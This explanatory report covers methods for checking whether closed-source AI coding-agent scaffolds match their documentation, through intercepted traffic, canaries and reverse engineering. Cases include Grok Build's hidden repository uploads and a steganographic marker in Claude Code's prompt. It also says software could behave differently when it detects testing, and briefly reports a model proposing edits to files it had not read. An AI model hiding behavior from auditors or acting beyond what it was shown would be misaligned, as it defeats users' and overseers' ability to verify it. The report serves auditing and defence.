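# Checking whether closed-source AI agent software does what its documentation says

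## What an agent scaffold does and where its parts run

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands and searching the web, until it finishes a task. This software is called the agent scaffold, or harness. It builds the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls and manages the session. Coding agents, which read and edit a programmer's files, are the best-studied kind. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Grok Build.

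Much of this software is proprietary. Claude Code and Cursor do not disclose their implementations (Valente, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, 2026), and Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of thirteen coding agents, covers only open-source ones. Someone who installs a closed agent gives it access to source code, passwords and a command line, and relies mainly on the vendor's documentation to know what it does with them. Outsiders can check that documentation by recording the agent's network traffic, taking apart the installed program, testing its outputs or rebuilding it from source. Some auditors and regulators can also look inside the company. Each method covers only some parts of the scaffold, so it helps to know the parts first.

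### One request, step by step

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found the same seven subsystems in all of them: a loop, a connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, coordination of sub-agents, and ways to add extensions. The core can be very small, as in Valente's teaching agent, Ark, which has an 18-line loop and a 33-line system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model ahead of the user's request). Commercial products add much more to this core; Claude Code, for example, has 43 tools.

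Suppose a programmer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows this request through OpenAI's scaffold. The client, the part of the scaffold installed on the user's machine, assembles text and sends it to OpenAI's server. The text contains instructions for the model in use, tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any project rules the user has written, the current folder, and finally the request.

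The server then arranges the package into the prompt that the model reads and adds its own system message. So the standing instructions come partly from the client, whose share is in a public code repository, and partly from the server, which controls the content of the system message.

The model replies with a tool request, here a command that prints the README. The client runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the server. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. The client therefore sends the server the contents of any file the model opens, and sends them again with each later call, because the model keeps no state between calls. The server returns the model's reasoning, and its compressed version of a long conversation, as encrypted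 blocks that the client stores and sends back but the user can't read.

The product also sends the vendor telemetry, which is data about use, errors or content beyond what the task needs. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Data usage* lists operational metrics, which the company says contain no code or file paths, and error reports, which go to Sentry, an outside logging service. If the user submits feedback, the client also sends the full conversation. Each of the three has its own switch. Many clients also fetch remote flags, which are settings the vendor can change from its servers without releasing a new version of the client. The coding agent Cline still contacts its vendor's servers to check these flags after the user has turned telemetry off.

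Other products divide the work differently. Cursor assembles the final prompt on its own servers, even for customers who pay the model provider directly with their own key, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor's *Privacy and data* describes a "self-hosted machines" arrangement in which the tools run on the customer's hardware and the loop stays in Cursor's cloud. In the web version of Claude Code, nearly everything, including a copy of the repository, is on machines that Anthropic manages. The table shows the typical case, in which the client runs on the user's computer.

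| Part | Where it runs or sits | What the user can observe | What only the vendor can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client code | User's machine | The installed program, plus its source if the vendor publishes it | The original source of a closed client |
| Local prompts | Client and project files | The full text, on disk or in recorded traffic | How the server rearranges them |
| Server-added prompts | Vendor's servers | Indirect signs in the model's answers | The text |
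| Model choice | Client names a model, server routes the request | The name requested and the name returned | Which model answered |
| Telemetry | Client sends, vendor or its contractor receives | Content and destination, in recorded traffic, unless the client encrypts the content separately | What happens after arrival |
| Remote flags | Vendor's servers set them, client applies them | The values sent to one's own account | Other users' values, and flags that act only on the server |
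| Stored data | Vendor's servers, with some copies on the user's disk | Local transcripts | Server copies, their deletion and their use |

### Four kinds of mismatch

Undocumented behavior is anything the product does that its public documentation omits or contradicts, regardless of harm or intent. Even a harmless diagnostic message counts if the documentation does not mention it. When a user turns on codebase indexing, Cursor uploads the code in chunks to compute embeddings, which are numerical summaries that make the code searchable. This upload goes beyond what a single request needs, but it does not count as undocumented because Cursor documents it.

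One kind is undisclosed transmission, where the product sends data that its documentation gives users no reason to expect. The best-known case is Grok Build. In July 2026, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) showed the client uploading entire repositories.

Undisclosed instructions are harder to catch. The vendor adds text to the prompt that changes how the agent acts, and the user never sees it. A hypothetical example is an instruction to recommend the vendor's own cloud service. OpenAI and Cursor both acknowledge that their servers help produce the final prompt, so such text could be added there, but this doesn't show whether any is.

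Some settings do not do what users take them to do. Grok Build had a switch labeled "Improve the model", but turning it off did not stop the uploads. The Hacker News (2026) explained that training and transmission had separate controls, and users could see only one. Milder versions are common, and vendors often document them. Claude Code has a switch that turns off all "nonessential" traffic, yet the client still sends Anthropic the hostname of each web page it is about to fetch, for a safety check with its own opt-out. OpenAI lets Codex users opt out of training through a privacy portal, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that this choice does not affect a separate Codex setting for training on "full environments". Both vendors' pages disclose these exceptions, but a user who read only the setting's label would miss them.

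The last kind is an unannounced change. Grok Build's uploads appeared to stop without users installing an update, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). That change favored users, but it meant that tests run one week and the next would give different results for the same installed program. GitHub, by contrast, announced on March 25, 2026 that it would start training on individual Copilot users' interactions on April 24 unless they opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gives the date and the plans affected.

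Scaffold behavior is separate from misbehavior by the model. While building Ark, Valente noticed that the model sometimes proposed edits to files it had never read, and added a line to the system prompt forbidding it. The model was at fault there, since the scaffold was working as written. In Grok Build, the scaffold was responsible, and the upload went ahead even when the prompt told the model to open no files. Tests of the model's honesty or competence would have missed this because the model had no part in it. Undisclosed instructions can make the two causes hard to tell apart. If an agent keeps recommending one company's products, the cause may be the model's training or a sentence in its prompt, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which.

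### What vendors promise about data

Vendors' data policies cover three different events: transmission, when data leaves the user's machine; retention, when the vendor keeps it after answering the request; and training use, when the vendor uses it to develop a model. A promise about one doesn't cover the others. The vendor of Grok Build (earlier xAI and SpaceXAI, now SpaceXSI) stores API requests for 30 days by default and does not train on them, according to SpaceXSI's *Security*.

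*Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of such promises. It scores five assistants on 14 criteria, giving 0 for "not met", 1 for "partly met" and 2 for "fully met". The criteria fall into three categories, which a legal expert and a data protection officer weighted at 42.5% for technical safeguards, 32.5% for data governance and legal compliance, and 25% for transparency and user control. Each assistant's total is the weighted sum of its category scores, scaled to 100. Google Gemini scored highest with 89.25, followed by Anthropic's Claude (81.88), GitHub Copilot (78.75), Amazon Q Developer (72.38) and OpenAI's GPT models (68).

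Two weaknesses were common among the five vendors. Every vendor except Claude's trained on data from consumer or free accounts unless the user opted out, and four of the five left it to users to keep passwords and keys out of their prompts.

AL-Maamari worked from documents and tested no software. The evidence included outside material such as audit reports, court orders and fines, and it revealed at least one conflict, in which a court had ordered OpenAI to keep data that OpenAI's policy said would be deleted. But most of the score measures the quality of a vendor's stated commitments. A vendor earns marks for describing its telemetry clearly, whether or not the description is accurate, so a product could score in the high eighties and still upload every file on the disk.

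The documents were also a snapshot from mid-2025, and several have changed. Anthropic now lets individual Claude users choose whether their data is used for training, and keeps the data for five years if they allow it and 30 days if they don't. The page that describes this setting used to list Statsig, an outside analytics service, as the recipient of Claude Code's metrics, and now lists Anthropic. Copilot's new training policy dates from April 2026. GitHub says the policy excludes private repositories "at rest", and that it chose this phrase deliberately because code that Copilot processes from a private repository during use can go into training unless the user opts out.

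### Why "not retained" does not mean "not sent"

The strongest promise is zero data retention, which is mostly reserved for business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it as not keeping prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* defines it similarly, as processing prompts in real time and not storing them after returning the response. Under both definitions, the company still receives the prompt. OpenAI, for example, runs automated safety checks on the content of these customers' requests, which requires receiving the text.

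Zero retention can increase what the client sends. OpenAI's interface has an option that lets the server store earlier turns so that the client need not repeat them. Bolin explains that Codex resends everything instead of using this option, partly because storing the conversation on the server would conflict with zero retention.

The promise also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the promise does not cover Claude Code usage statistics for customers who connect with a key and leave metrics on. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists several of the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which it keeps prompts for at least 30 days by default. Eligible customers have a temporary exemption.

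Grok Build's current privacy command is a retention control. SpaceXSI says the command disables "code data retention" but does not say whether it affects transmission. In July, cereblab tested the command on recorded traffic and found that it did not block what the client sent.

### Three questions for any test

A product's documents alone cannot show whether the product follows them. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* compared five agents' policies in July 2026 and judged that outsiders could partly verify Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, but could not verify Cursor or Copilot at all. Arize sells monitoring software for coding agents and worked from documents, so its verdicts are a starting point. For any method that goes further, we need to ask what the tester examined, whether that is what actually runs, and under which conditions the tester observed it.

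A tester who examines only a policy, a source file, a recorded request or a server may learn little about the other three. For example, a complete recording of Codex's traffic would contain the client's instructions but not the server's system message.

Even with source code, it can be unclear whether the code examined is the code that runs. Barbaste and colleagues had to rely on a circulating source snapshot for Claude Code because Anthropic had not published the code. Some of their results also soon became outdated. When they compared eight of the agents with versions from one quarter earlier, they had to substantially revise three of their previous observations. They also found that rules of behavior were moving from prompts into configuration, so someone who reads only the prompts now sees less of what governs the agent.

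Conditions are the easiest of the three to overlook. Claude Code sends usage metrics by default when it connects through Anthropic's own service, but not when it connects through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Since version 2.1.126, a company that hosts the product can change the default for those cloud connections. A tester who recorded one session through Amazon's cloud would probably see no metrics, and would be wrong to conclude that Claude Code never sends them. The type of connection is a trigger, a condition under which a behavior switches on. Anthropic documents this trigger, but when a vendor doesn't document one, a tester has to guess which conditions to vary.

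## Recording network traffic

The most direct way to find out what an agent sends is to run it and record what leaves the machine. The tester observes the program that users run, so the tester does not have to assume that it matches a policy or a published source file. This method also works without the vendor's cooperation. The main tool is an interception proxy, a program that, with the tester's consent, decrypts and records traffic between the client and its servers.

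### Setting up a test

Agents encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol that also protects web browsing. Before sending a request, the client checks that a trusted authority signed the server's certificate. A tester gets past this check by creating a private authority and configuring the client to trust it. A proxy can then pose as the server, read each request, encrypt it again and forward it to the real destination. McCanna points out in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* that only the client's settings need to change, because the proxy's connection to the server is an ordinary one.

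The tester should first isolate the agent to know which program made each request. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, a 2025 study for the network-security company Chaser Systems, Pye put the agent, the proxy and a name-lookup service in three separate sandboxes. The agent was the only program in its sandbox and could reach the internet only through the proxy. This also dealt with a problem Pye noticed early on, that some parts of the editors ignored the proxy settings. A tester who relied on those settings would have missed some of the traffic without realizing it.

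How to install the certificate depends on how the vendor built the client. Claude Code runs on Node.js, which can read an extra certificate from an environment variable, so McCanna could make only one process on the computer trust the proxy. Programs written in Go or Rust use the system's certificate store instead. For Cursor, Pye also had to turn off two of the editor's connection features.

Next, the tester plants canaries, which are markers that each appear in only one file. If a canary turns up in the traffic, the client must have sent the file that contains it. It helps to put one in a file that the task requires, one in an unrelated file, and one in a file of fake passwords.

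The tester then gives the agent the same tasks several times and changes one privacy setting between runs. Leftover settings can spoil the comparison. A commenter on cereblab's analysis of Grok Build reported that two telemetry switches in the client's configuration file had no effect, but withdrew the claim the same day. Environment variables on the test machine had overridden the file, and both switches worked once those were removed. Pye avoided this sort of mistake by clearing the editor's configuration, cache and hidden project files before every run.

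Finally, the tester sorts the requests by destination and size, and opens the ones that look out of place. McCanna's recording of Claude Code 2.1.168 contained model calls to Anthropic, web pages that the client fetched directly from their sites, and usage metrics sent to Datadog, an outside monitoring service. Anthropic's *Data usage* page names Anthropic as the recipient of those metrics. This discrepancy is worth following up, but it doesn't yet prove undocumented behavior, since the page and the recording may cover different versions, and vendors often list their contractors on another page. The recording also contained McCanna's login token in plain text, which anyone publishing a capture has to remove.

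### The Grok Build upload

The best-known use of this method is cereblab's July 2026 analysis of Grok Build 0.2.93. The researcher ran the client on a Mac, using an ordinary consumer login and repositories containing fake secrets, and routed its traffic through mitmproxy, a free interception proxy.

The first finding was that the client sent out two copies of the files that the agent read. One copy went to the vendor inside the model request, as with any cloud agent, and a file of fake passwords was sent this way with nothing blanked out. The client packed the second copy, which the model did not need in order to answer, into an archive of the session and sent it through a separate storage channel, bound for a Google Cloud bucket named "grok-code-session-traces".

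To see whether the client also sent files the agent had not read, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and read nothing. A text search of the requests did not find the unread file's marker. However, the search would miss a marker inside compressed data, and cereblab had been unable to unpack the storage upload that might have held the file. The result therefore applied only to the model channel.

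In the next test, cereblab measured volume by filling a repository with 12 GB of random data, which doesn't compress. The agent read none of it. By the time the researcher stopped recording, the storage channel had carried 5.10 GiB, nearly all of it in 73 pieces of about 75 MB, and the server had accepted every piece. That was about 27,800 times as much data as the model channel had carried, which was 192 KB in five requests. Since 192 KB can't hold 5 GiB of files, the model never received them.

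Traffic volume shows that a lot of data left, but not which files it included. To check for a particular file, cereblab returned to a real project, planted a canary (a marker that can be searched for later) in a file and told the agent: "Do not read or open any files." The client uploaded a git bundle of about 152 KB. A git bundle is a single file containing a repository and its history, from which anyone can restore a working copy. From the captured bundle, cereblab recovered 47 files and four commits, including the unread file with its canary intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

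| | Model channel | Storage channel |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agent read | Sent in full | Sent again, in an archive of the session |
| Tracked files the agent did not read | Marker not found | Sent in a git bundle, with the project's history |
| Volume in the 12 GB test | 192 KB | 5.10 GiB when the recording stopped |
| After the account reached its usage limit | Server refused requests | Server kept accepting uploads |

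A password that a developer committed and later deleted is still in the repository's commit history. The Hacker News advised users to replace any credential that had ever been in a tracked file.

cereblab ran the bundle test with "Improve the model" switched off, and the server's reply to the client's request for its settings still included the line "trace_upload_enabled: true". So the recording contained both the upload and the instruction that permitted it.

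Other users reported similar behavior, though on weaker evidence. The commenter with the leftover settings had the identical program on a second machine, and found 339 log entries for queued uploads across four repositories. In one session, the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. The log entries don't show whether the server received the uploads. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who described seeing the client upload SSH keys, a password manager's database and personal photos from a home directory.

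cereblab also published a list of things the analysis did not prove:

- It did not show that the vendor trained on the data, since the recordings end where the vendor's servers begin.
- It did not test whether the client sent files that Git had been told to ignore. All the fake secrets were in tracked files.
- It did not use realistic-looking keys, so a filter for those could exist.
- It did not show a complete 12 GB upload, and the logs from smaller repositories, between 64 MB and 3 GB, were not saved.
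- It did not cover every type of account or combination of settings.
- It did not include a full search of the vendor's documentation. cereblab had checked the install script and the quickstart materials.

The last item matters most for judging whether the upload was undocumented. A recording can prove that a client sent something, but showing that no document mentions it requires searching the documents, and the search here was narrow.

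### The mistake in the first draft

Before the proxy recordings, cereblab had concluded nearly the opposite. An early draft stated that the large uploads failed and that the client then deleted them locally, so the code never left the machine. The evidence was that nettop, a Mac tool that counts network traffic, showed less than 1 MB for the Grok process.

The counter measured that process correctly, but a separate process uploaded the data. Some of the data went directly to Google's addresses, so counting traffic to the vendor's own servers would have missed it too. cereblab withdrew the conclusion after the proxy captured the uploads.

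The client's upload queue, a folder on the user's disk, empties both when an upload succeeds and when the client gives up on one, so an emptying queue does not prove that an upload succeeded. An earlier draft had treated it as a sign of upload, and cereblab retracted that as well. The final analysis counts only requests that the proxy recorded and the server accepted. Isolating the whole machine or sandbox, as Pye did, is more practical than watching one process because the tester does not need to know in advance how many processes the product starts.

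### The shutoff and the company's reply

On July 13, the day after cereblab's captures, the same 0.2.93 program stopped uploading. cereblab recorded no storage requests in six more runs. The server's settings reply now contained "disable_codebase_upload: true", and trace uploads were off. The Hacker News reported that a developer, Peter Dedene, received the same setting on another account. The vendor, then called SpaceXAI, had stopped the uploads with a remote flag. According to a separate analysis that The Hacker News cites, version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code, so the vendor could turn the uploads back on without an update.

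The company pointed users to its /privacy command, which it said would also delete data that the client had already synced. Arize reports that when cereblab tested the command, session traces still uploaded in full. This is hard to reconcile with the six runs that recorded no storage requests, unless cereblab tested the command at a different time or the traces took another route.

The company's public statements were mostly about retention. SpaceXAI said it never retained code or traces from teams with zero data retention, and that the same policy covered use through an API key. Elon Musk promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted." On July 15 the company said it had turned off default retention for all Grok Build users from July 12 and was deleting the coding data it had kept. It published the client's source code the same day.

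That July 15 statement, which Willison reproduces, also included the claim that "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." The recordings contradict this if it refers to the "Improve the model" switch. But the commenter who found the 339 log entries also found that a line in the client's local configuration file blocked the whole-repository upload, even when other settings were configured to force it on. The company may have meant that line, in which case the statement could be accurate but of little use to someone who had only seen the settings menu.

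Gergely objected in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that the company had not explained why it collected Git history and password files, which are of little use for debugging. Axios listed other open questions, including how many users were affected, how long the company had kept the data and whether anyone had looked at it. On July 28 the company added a section on Grok Build's retention settings to its security FAQ, according to the Tech Dev Notes changelog (2026).

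Nobody outside the company can use recorded traffic to confirm the deletion. Deleting a file from a storage bucket sends nothing to the user's machine, and if the server did send a confirmation message, it would be only another statement by the vendor. Arize noted in mid-July that no independent audit of the deletion existed.

### Comparing agents

Pye's older and broader study covered seven products between July and September 2025: Junie, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, Zed, Copilot and Cursor. Each received the same series of tasks, based on a small copy of the game Flappy Bird. The agent had to learn the code, add a leaderboard backed by a database, commit the result, upload a test report to a public file-sharing site and try to read the user's Amazon cloud credentials.

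Where the product allowed it, Pye ran these tasks under three conditions: telemetry off, telemetry on, and telemetry on with the proxy blocking the addresses that received it. Comparing the first two conditions tests whether the telemetry setting works. The third condition tests whether the product still works when its telemetry is blocked, and it stayed usable in every case Pye tried.

The clearest mismatch was in Copilot. With VS Code's telemetry level set to "off", requests still went to three telemetry addresses. Two of these received a total of six requests, which had no content but carried a client identifier and version numbers in their headers. Traffic to the third address, a Microsoft monitoring service, looked the same whether telemetry was on or off. The amount of traffic was small, and Pye does not report any source code in it.

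Zed had a subtler version of the problem. Telemetry was on when the editor first opened, so a user who switched it off during the welcome screens had already sent one report. A tester who prepared the configuration file in advance, as Pye did for the main run, would have missed that report.

The recordings of other agents mainly showed how much data they sent by default. In one run, Claude Code made almost a thousand telemetry requests totalling 2.4 MB, mostly identifiers and metadata. Pye also found that Junie sent some text to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini even though Claude Sonnet 4 was the selected model.

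Cursor's traffic was the hardest to read. It sent messages in Protobuf, a compact binary format that is hard to interpret without the vendor's field definitions, and some of the data inside was encoded again. Pye could make out file paths, prompts and the full text of some source files, but large parts of the recording remained unclear. Cursor had no telemetry switch, only a Privacy Mode that mainly covered the use of data for training. Telemetry looked the same and the client uploaded files whether Privacy Mode was on or off, so Pye could not tell from the recording whether Cursor kept its promise about training.

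Blocking sometimes changed what the agent did, so counts from a blocked run are a poor measure of normal use. When its telemetry address was blocked, Gemini CLI made over a hundred more telemetry requests than before and tried to send about 150 times as much data, probably because it kept retrying. Claude Code began sending many more empty requests to Anthropic.

Chaser Systems sells a firewall that filters this kind of traffic, so it has an interest in the result, but Pye published the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. The larger problem is that Pye tested Claude Code 1.0.85 and Codex 0.9.0, and both have changed a great deal since.

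After the Grok Build incident, cereblab ran the same kind of test on three rivals and found no repository bundle from Claude Code or Codex, The Hacker News reported. Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but a usage quota stopped its test on a realistic task before it finished.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) repeated the comparison in October with Claude Code 2.1.270, Codex 0.147.0 and Gemini CLI 0.55.1. Each agent ran three times on one machine with default settings. The testers planted canaries in four places, but none of the nine recordings contained a canary or the signature of a git bundle. The only large upload outside the model channel was about 400 KB of metrics from Codex, which included metric names but no file contents. Codex had contacted a single address and sent almost no telemetry in Pye's tests a year earlier, so the older result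 no longer describes the product.

The October recordings are weak evidence that the three agents don't upload repositories. The Stochastic Parrot is an automated site that uses Claude as its judge, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also makes one of the agents tested. Three runs could also miss an occasional upload. If a client uploaded the repository in a random third of sessions, three runs in a row would still show no upload about 30% of the time. If the upload depended on a condition the test never met, more runs of the same test would not reveal it. The recordings do make it unlikely that any of these versions uploads every repository by default, as Grok Build did.

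### Evidence from apps

Researchers have recorded traffic from only a handful of coding agents, too few to tell how often such products contradict their documentation. Studies of phone apps have much larger samples. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Andow, Mahmud et al., 2020) compared the data flows of 13,796 Android apps with their privacy policies. Up to 42.4% of the apps sent sensitive data in a way the policy omitted or described incorrectly.

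Their method also considered who received the data. For example, a policy might state that the developer collects a device identifier, while the app sends it to an advertising company. Methods that ignored the recipient would have wrongly passed up to 38.4% of the apps. The same distinction applies when an agent sends metrics to an outside monitoring service but its documentation names only the vendor.

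*OVRseen* (Trimananda, Le and colleagues, 2022), a study of 140 apps for Oculus virtual-reality headsets, found that about 70% of the data flows it recorded were not properly disclosed in the apps' policies. This percentage is higher than the previous study's, but that study counted apps rather than individual flows. Both studies used software to interpret the policies, so some of the mismatches may come from the software misreading vague legal text.

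These figures don't transfer directly to coding agents. Many phone apps come from small developers who include advertising code they did not write, whereas the leading agents come from a few large companies under close scrutiny. But the studies show that mismatches are common enough in ordinary software to be worth testing for, and that researchers can run these tests on thousands of products. Nobody has built an equivalent test for agents, where the sensitive data is mostly free-form text and code rather than a short list of identifiers.

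### What a recording can miss

A vendor can make interception much harder through certificate pinning, in which the client accepts only a particular certificate and so rejects the proxy's. Grok Build did not use pinning to block cereblab's proxy, and Pye eventually got all seven agents to accept a proxy. If a future client uses pinning, the tester can remove the check, but then has to show that the modified program behaves like the original.

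Some information remains visible without decryption. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarizes several studies of encrypted traffic from AI products. In one, researchers used only the lengths of the pieces in which a chatbot streamed its answers to reconstruct 27% of the answers and infer the topic of 53%. Another study identified the agent behind each recording with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications. *ANT* (2026), a dataset for this kind of analysis, includes a Claude Code session in which bursts of traffic appear near the start of each new type of action.

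These methods can show that an agent is running and roughly what it is doing, but not whether a request contained a particular file. In the 12 GB test, Grok Build's model and storage channels used the same server name and differed only in the part of the address that TLS hides. Someone monitoring only server names would have seen one expected destination. The total volume would have looked suspicious for the 12 GB repository, but probably not for the 152 KB bundle.

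Decryption doesn't always make traffic readable either. Cursor uses a binary format, and Codex passes encrypted blocks back and forth. A client could also compress or encrypt a file before putting it in a request, and a plain search for canaries would then find nothing. cereblab could read the upload it captured only because it was a git bundle, a standard format that Git can open. A tester can look for unexplained traffic volume or try to unpack each upload, but a small, separately encrypted message may stay unreadable.

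Sorting traffic by destination also fails when telemetry and model calls go to the same servers. In Pye's tests, Cursor sent most of both through the same two servers, so a company could not block the telemetry by server name without also blocking the product. To separate them, a tester has to decrypt the traffic and look at the path of each request. If a vendor put usage data inside the model request itself, the tester would have to judge which fields the model needed.

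When an agent runs entirely in the vendor's cloud, only the commands and the results pass through the tester's network, so the proxy cannot record the agent's tool calls or what the cloud machine sends elsewhere.

A recording can test only vendors' promises about transmission, one of the three events that their data policies cover, because it ends when the server accepts the request. The proxy records the same traffic whether the vendor then keeps the data for 30 days, trains on it or passes it to a contractor. Pye found that turning on Codex's option to share data for training had no effect on the traffic.

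## Inspecting the shipped program

A traffic recording shows only what a client did in the recorded sessions. The installed program also contains code for other users and settings, which an analyst can read without waiting for it to run. Reverse engineering means working out how a program operates from the file the vendor ships, without the original source.

### From package to readable code

How hard a client is to inspect depends on how the vendor built it. Go and Rust compilers turn source code into machine code, which takes specialist tools to read. Claude Code is easier to read because it is a JavaScript program packaged with the software that runs it. Before release, a bundler joins the files and minifies the code, stripping the comments and replacing descriptive names with short, meaningless ones. The logic and most of the text survive. InfoQ (2026) notes that Claude Code's minified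 code and prompts were always available to anyone who wanted them.

An analyst first downloads a numbered version of the program, in this case from the public software registry npm, and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Other people can then use the hash to confirm that they are reading the same file.

The next step is to search the file for readable text. *Tell HN* (2026) gives four commands that download Claude Code 2.1.150, unpack it and extract the code around the name "heron_brook". That code registered a section of the system prompt whose text the client fetched over the network at startup.

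A search like this works only if the analyst knows what to look for. *How Claude Code actually works* describes a broader survey, in which minzique extracted about 3,000 JavaScript modules from each release, made them more readable and searched them for patterns such as web addresses and settings. Version 2.1.81 contained 784 distinct flag names, most of them labels for telemetry events, and the client read about 200 environment variables. Names like "marble_anvil" and "scarf_coffee" don't indicate what a flag does, so the analyst still has to read the code around each one.

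Finally, the analyst runs the suspected code, since a program can contain functions that nothing ever calls. The analyst can copy a function out and call it with chosen inputs, or modify the client to record its own activity. Zechner (2025) inserted a few lines into Claude Code that saved every request and response to a file, including the system prompt and tool definitions, which the client's own transcripts omit. A later post, *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself* (Zechner, 2025), also describes patching out a check that made the client exit under a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and examining it as it runs. Code inserted into one process can't record what another process sends, so this method could have missed Grok Build's uploads, as the Mac traffic counter did.

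### The marker in Claude Code

The best-known discovery made this way is a hidden marker in Claude Code's system prompt. The Reddit user LegitMichel777 first exposed it in late June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). KOCPC reports that the user started reading the program after noticing that its Remote Control feature stopped working behind a proxy. On June 30, Thereallo published the reconstructed code from version 2.1.196, with the file's hash and Anthropic's digital signature, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

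The code changed the line that tells the model the date, "Today's date is 2026-06-30." It worked in four steps:

1. The client read ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, a setting that sends requests to a server other than Anthropic's. If the setting was empty or named Anthropic's own server, the client wrote the ordinary line and stopped.
2. Otherwise, it compared the server's host name with a list of domains and a list of keywords.
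3. It chose one of four similar-looking apostrophes for the word "Today's", depending on which lists matched.
4. If the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, it replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes.

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The line could use any of four apostrophe characters and either of two separators, giving 4 × 2 = 8 possible states, or three bits of information. The table lists a host name for each apostrophe and the bytes a tester would see in a recording.

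| Host name matches | Example | Apostrophe | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | localhost | Ordinary (U+0027) | 27 |
| Domain list only | proxyai.com | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) | e2 80 99 |
| Keyword list only | api.deepseek.com | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | ca bc |
| Both lists | deepseek.cn | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | ca b9 |

In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) independently checked the finding and counted 147 entries on the domain list. The entries included large Chinese companies, services that resell access to Claude, and "cn", which matched every address ending in .cn. The 11 keywords were mostly names of Chinese AI developers and their services, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu".

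The client stored both lists in obfuscated form. Its developers had combined each byte with the number 91 using XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated. The letter "d" (number 100) became a question mark (number 63). They then encoded the result as base64, which represents arbitrary data as plain characters. This protection is weak because the program has to contain the instructions for reversing it, but a text search for "deepseek" would not have found the list.

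Schmalbach also compared older releases, which npm keeps. Version 2.1.90 wrote a plain date and version 2.1.91 called the new function, so the marker was introduced in 2.1.91, released on April 2. Traffic recordings can't be used to date a change unless someone recorded the right session at the time.

### Why a default traffic test would miss it

An interception proxy normally leaves the client pointed at Anthropic's server, so the marker code would have stopped at step 1. Repeating the test, planting canaries or turning telemetry on and off would have made no difference, because the reconstructed functions check only the server address and the time zone.

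Some testers do change the address. For example, minzique captured traffic by setting ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to their own proxy, which would have activated the marker code. But an address such as localhost matches neither list, and outside the two time zones the code produces the ordinary line, byte for byte, so the tester would have seen no sign that it had run.

To see all eight states, a tester needs to try one host name from each row of the table, first with the computer's clock set to Berlin time, for example, and then to Shanghai time. The tester doesn't have to send real requests to a reseller. The keyword check accepts any host name that contains the keyword, so "deepseek.localhost", an address on the tester's own machine, would work, and the computer's hosts file can redirect the other names to that machine. The tester also has to compare bytes, since the apostrophes look alike in most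 fonts.

Schmalbach ran the reconstructed function on five combinations of address and time zone and got the expected line each time, but captured no live traffic. These results, the signed binary and Anthropic's later acknowledgment are together strong evidence that the client produced the marker.

### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a behavior appears at random in a fraction *p* of sessions. The chance that one session misses it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent sessions all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

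*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

The approximation holds for small *p* because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Share of sessions with the behavior | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 100 sessions miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 99% |

If a behavior occurs in 1 in 1,000 sessions, a tester needs to run about 3,000 sessions to be likely to see it. Pye's study of seven agents and The Stochastic Parrot's comparison of three used far fewer sessions for each product.

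The formula also assumes that every session has the same chance of showing the behavior. On a machine in Berlin with the default server, the marker had no chance of appearing, however many sessions the tester ran. A vendor that wanted to avoid detection could also make its software behave differently when it detects signs of a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

With about 200 environment variables, a tester who must guess the trigger has 19,900 pairs to try, and ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL alone can hold any address. Someone who has read the code knows which two inputs matter and what values to give them, and can cover every outcome in eight runs, however rare the trigger is among users.

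The analyst still has to find the relevant lines. The marker was in a public package for 89 days before anyone reported it, even though developers study the product closely. Comparing each release with the previous one would have narrowed the search, because the change to the date line first appeared in version 2.1.91. The release notes for that version did not list the change.

### Anthropic's explanation and the objections to it

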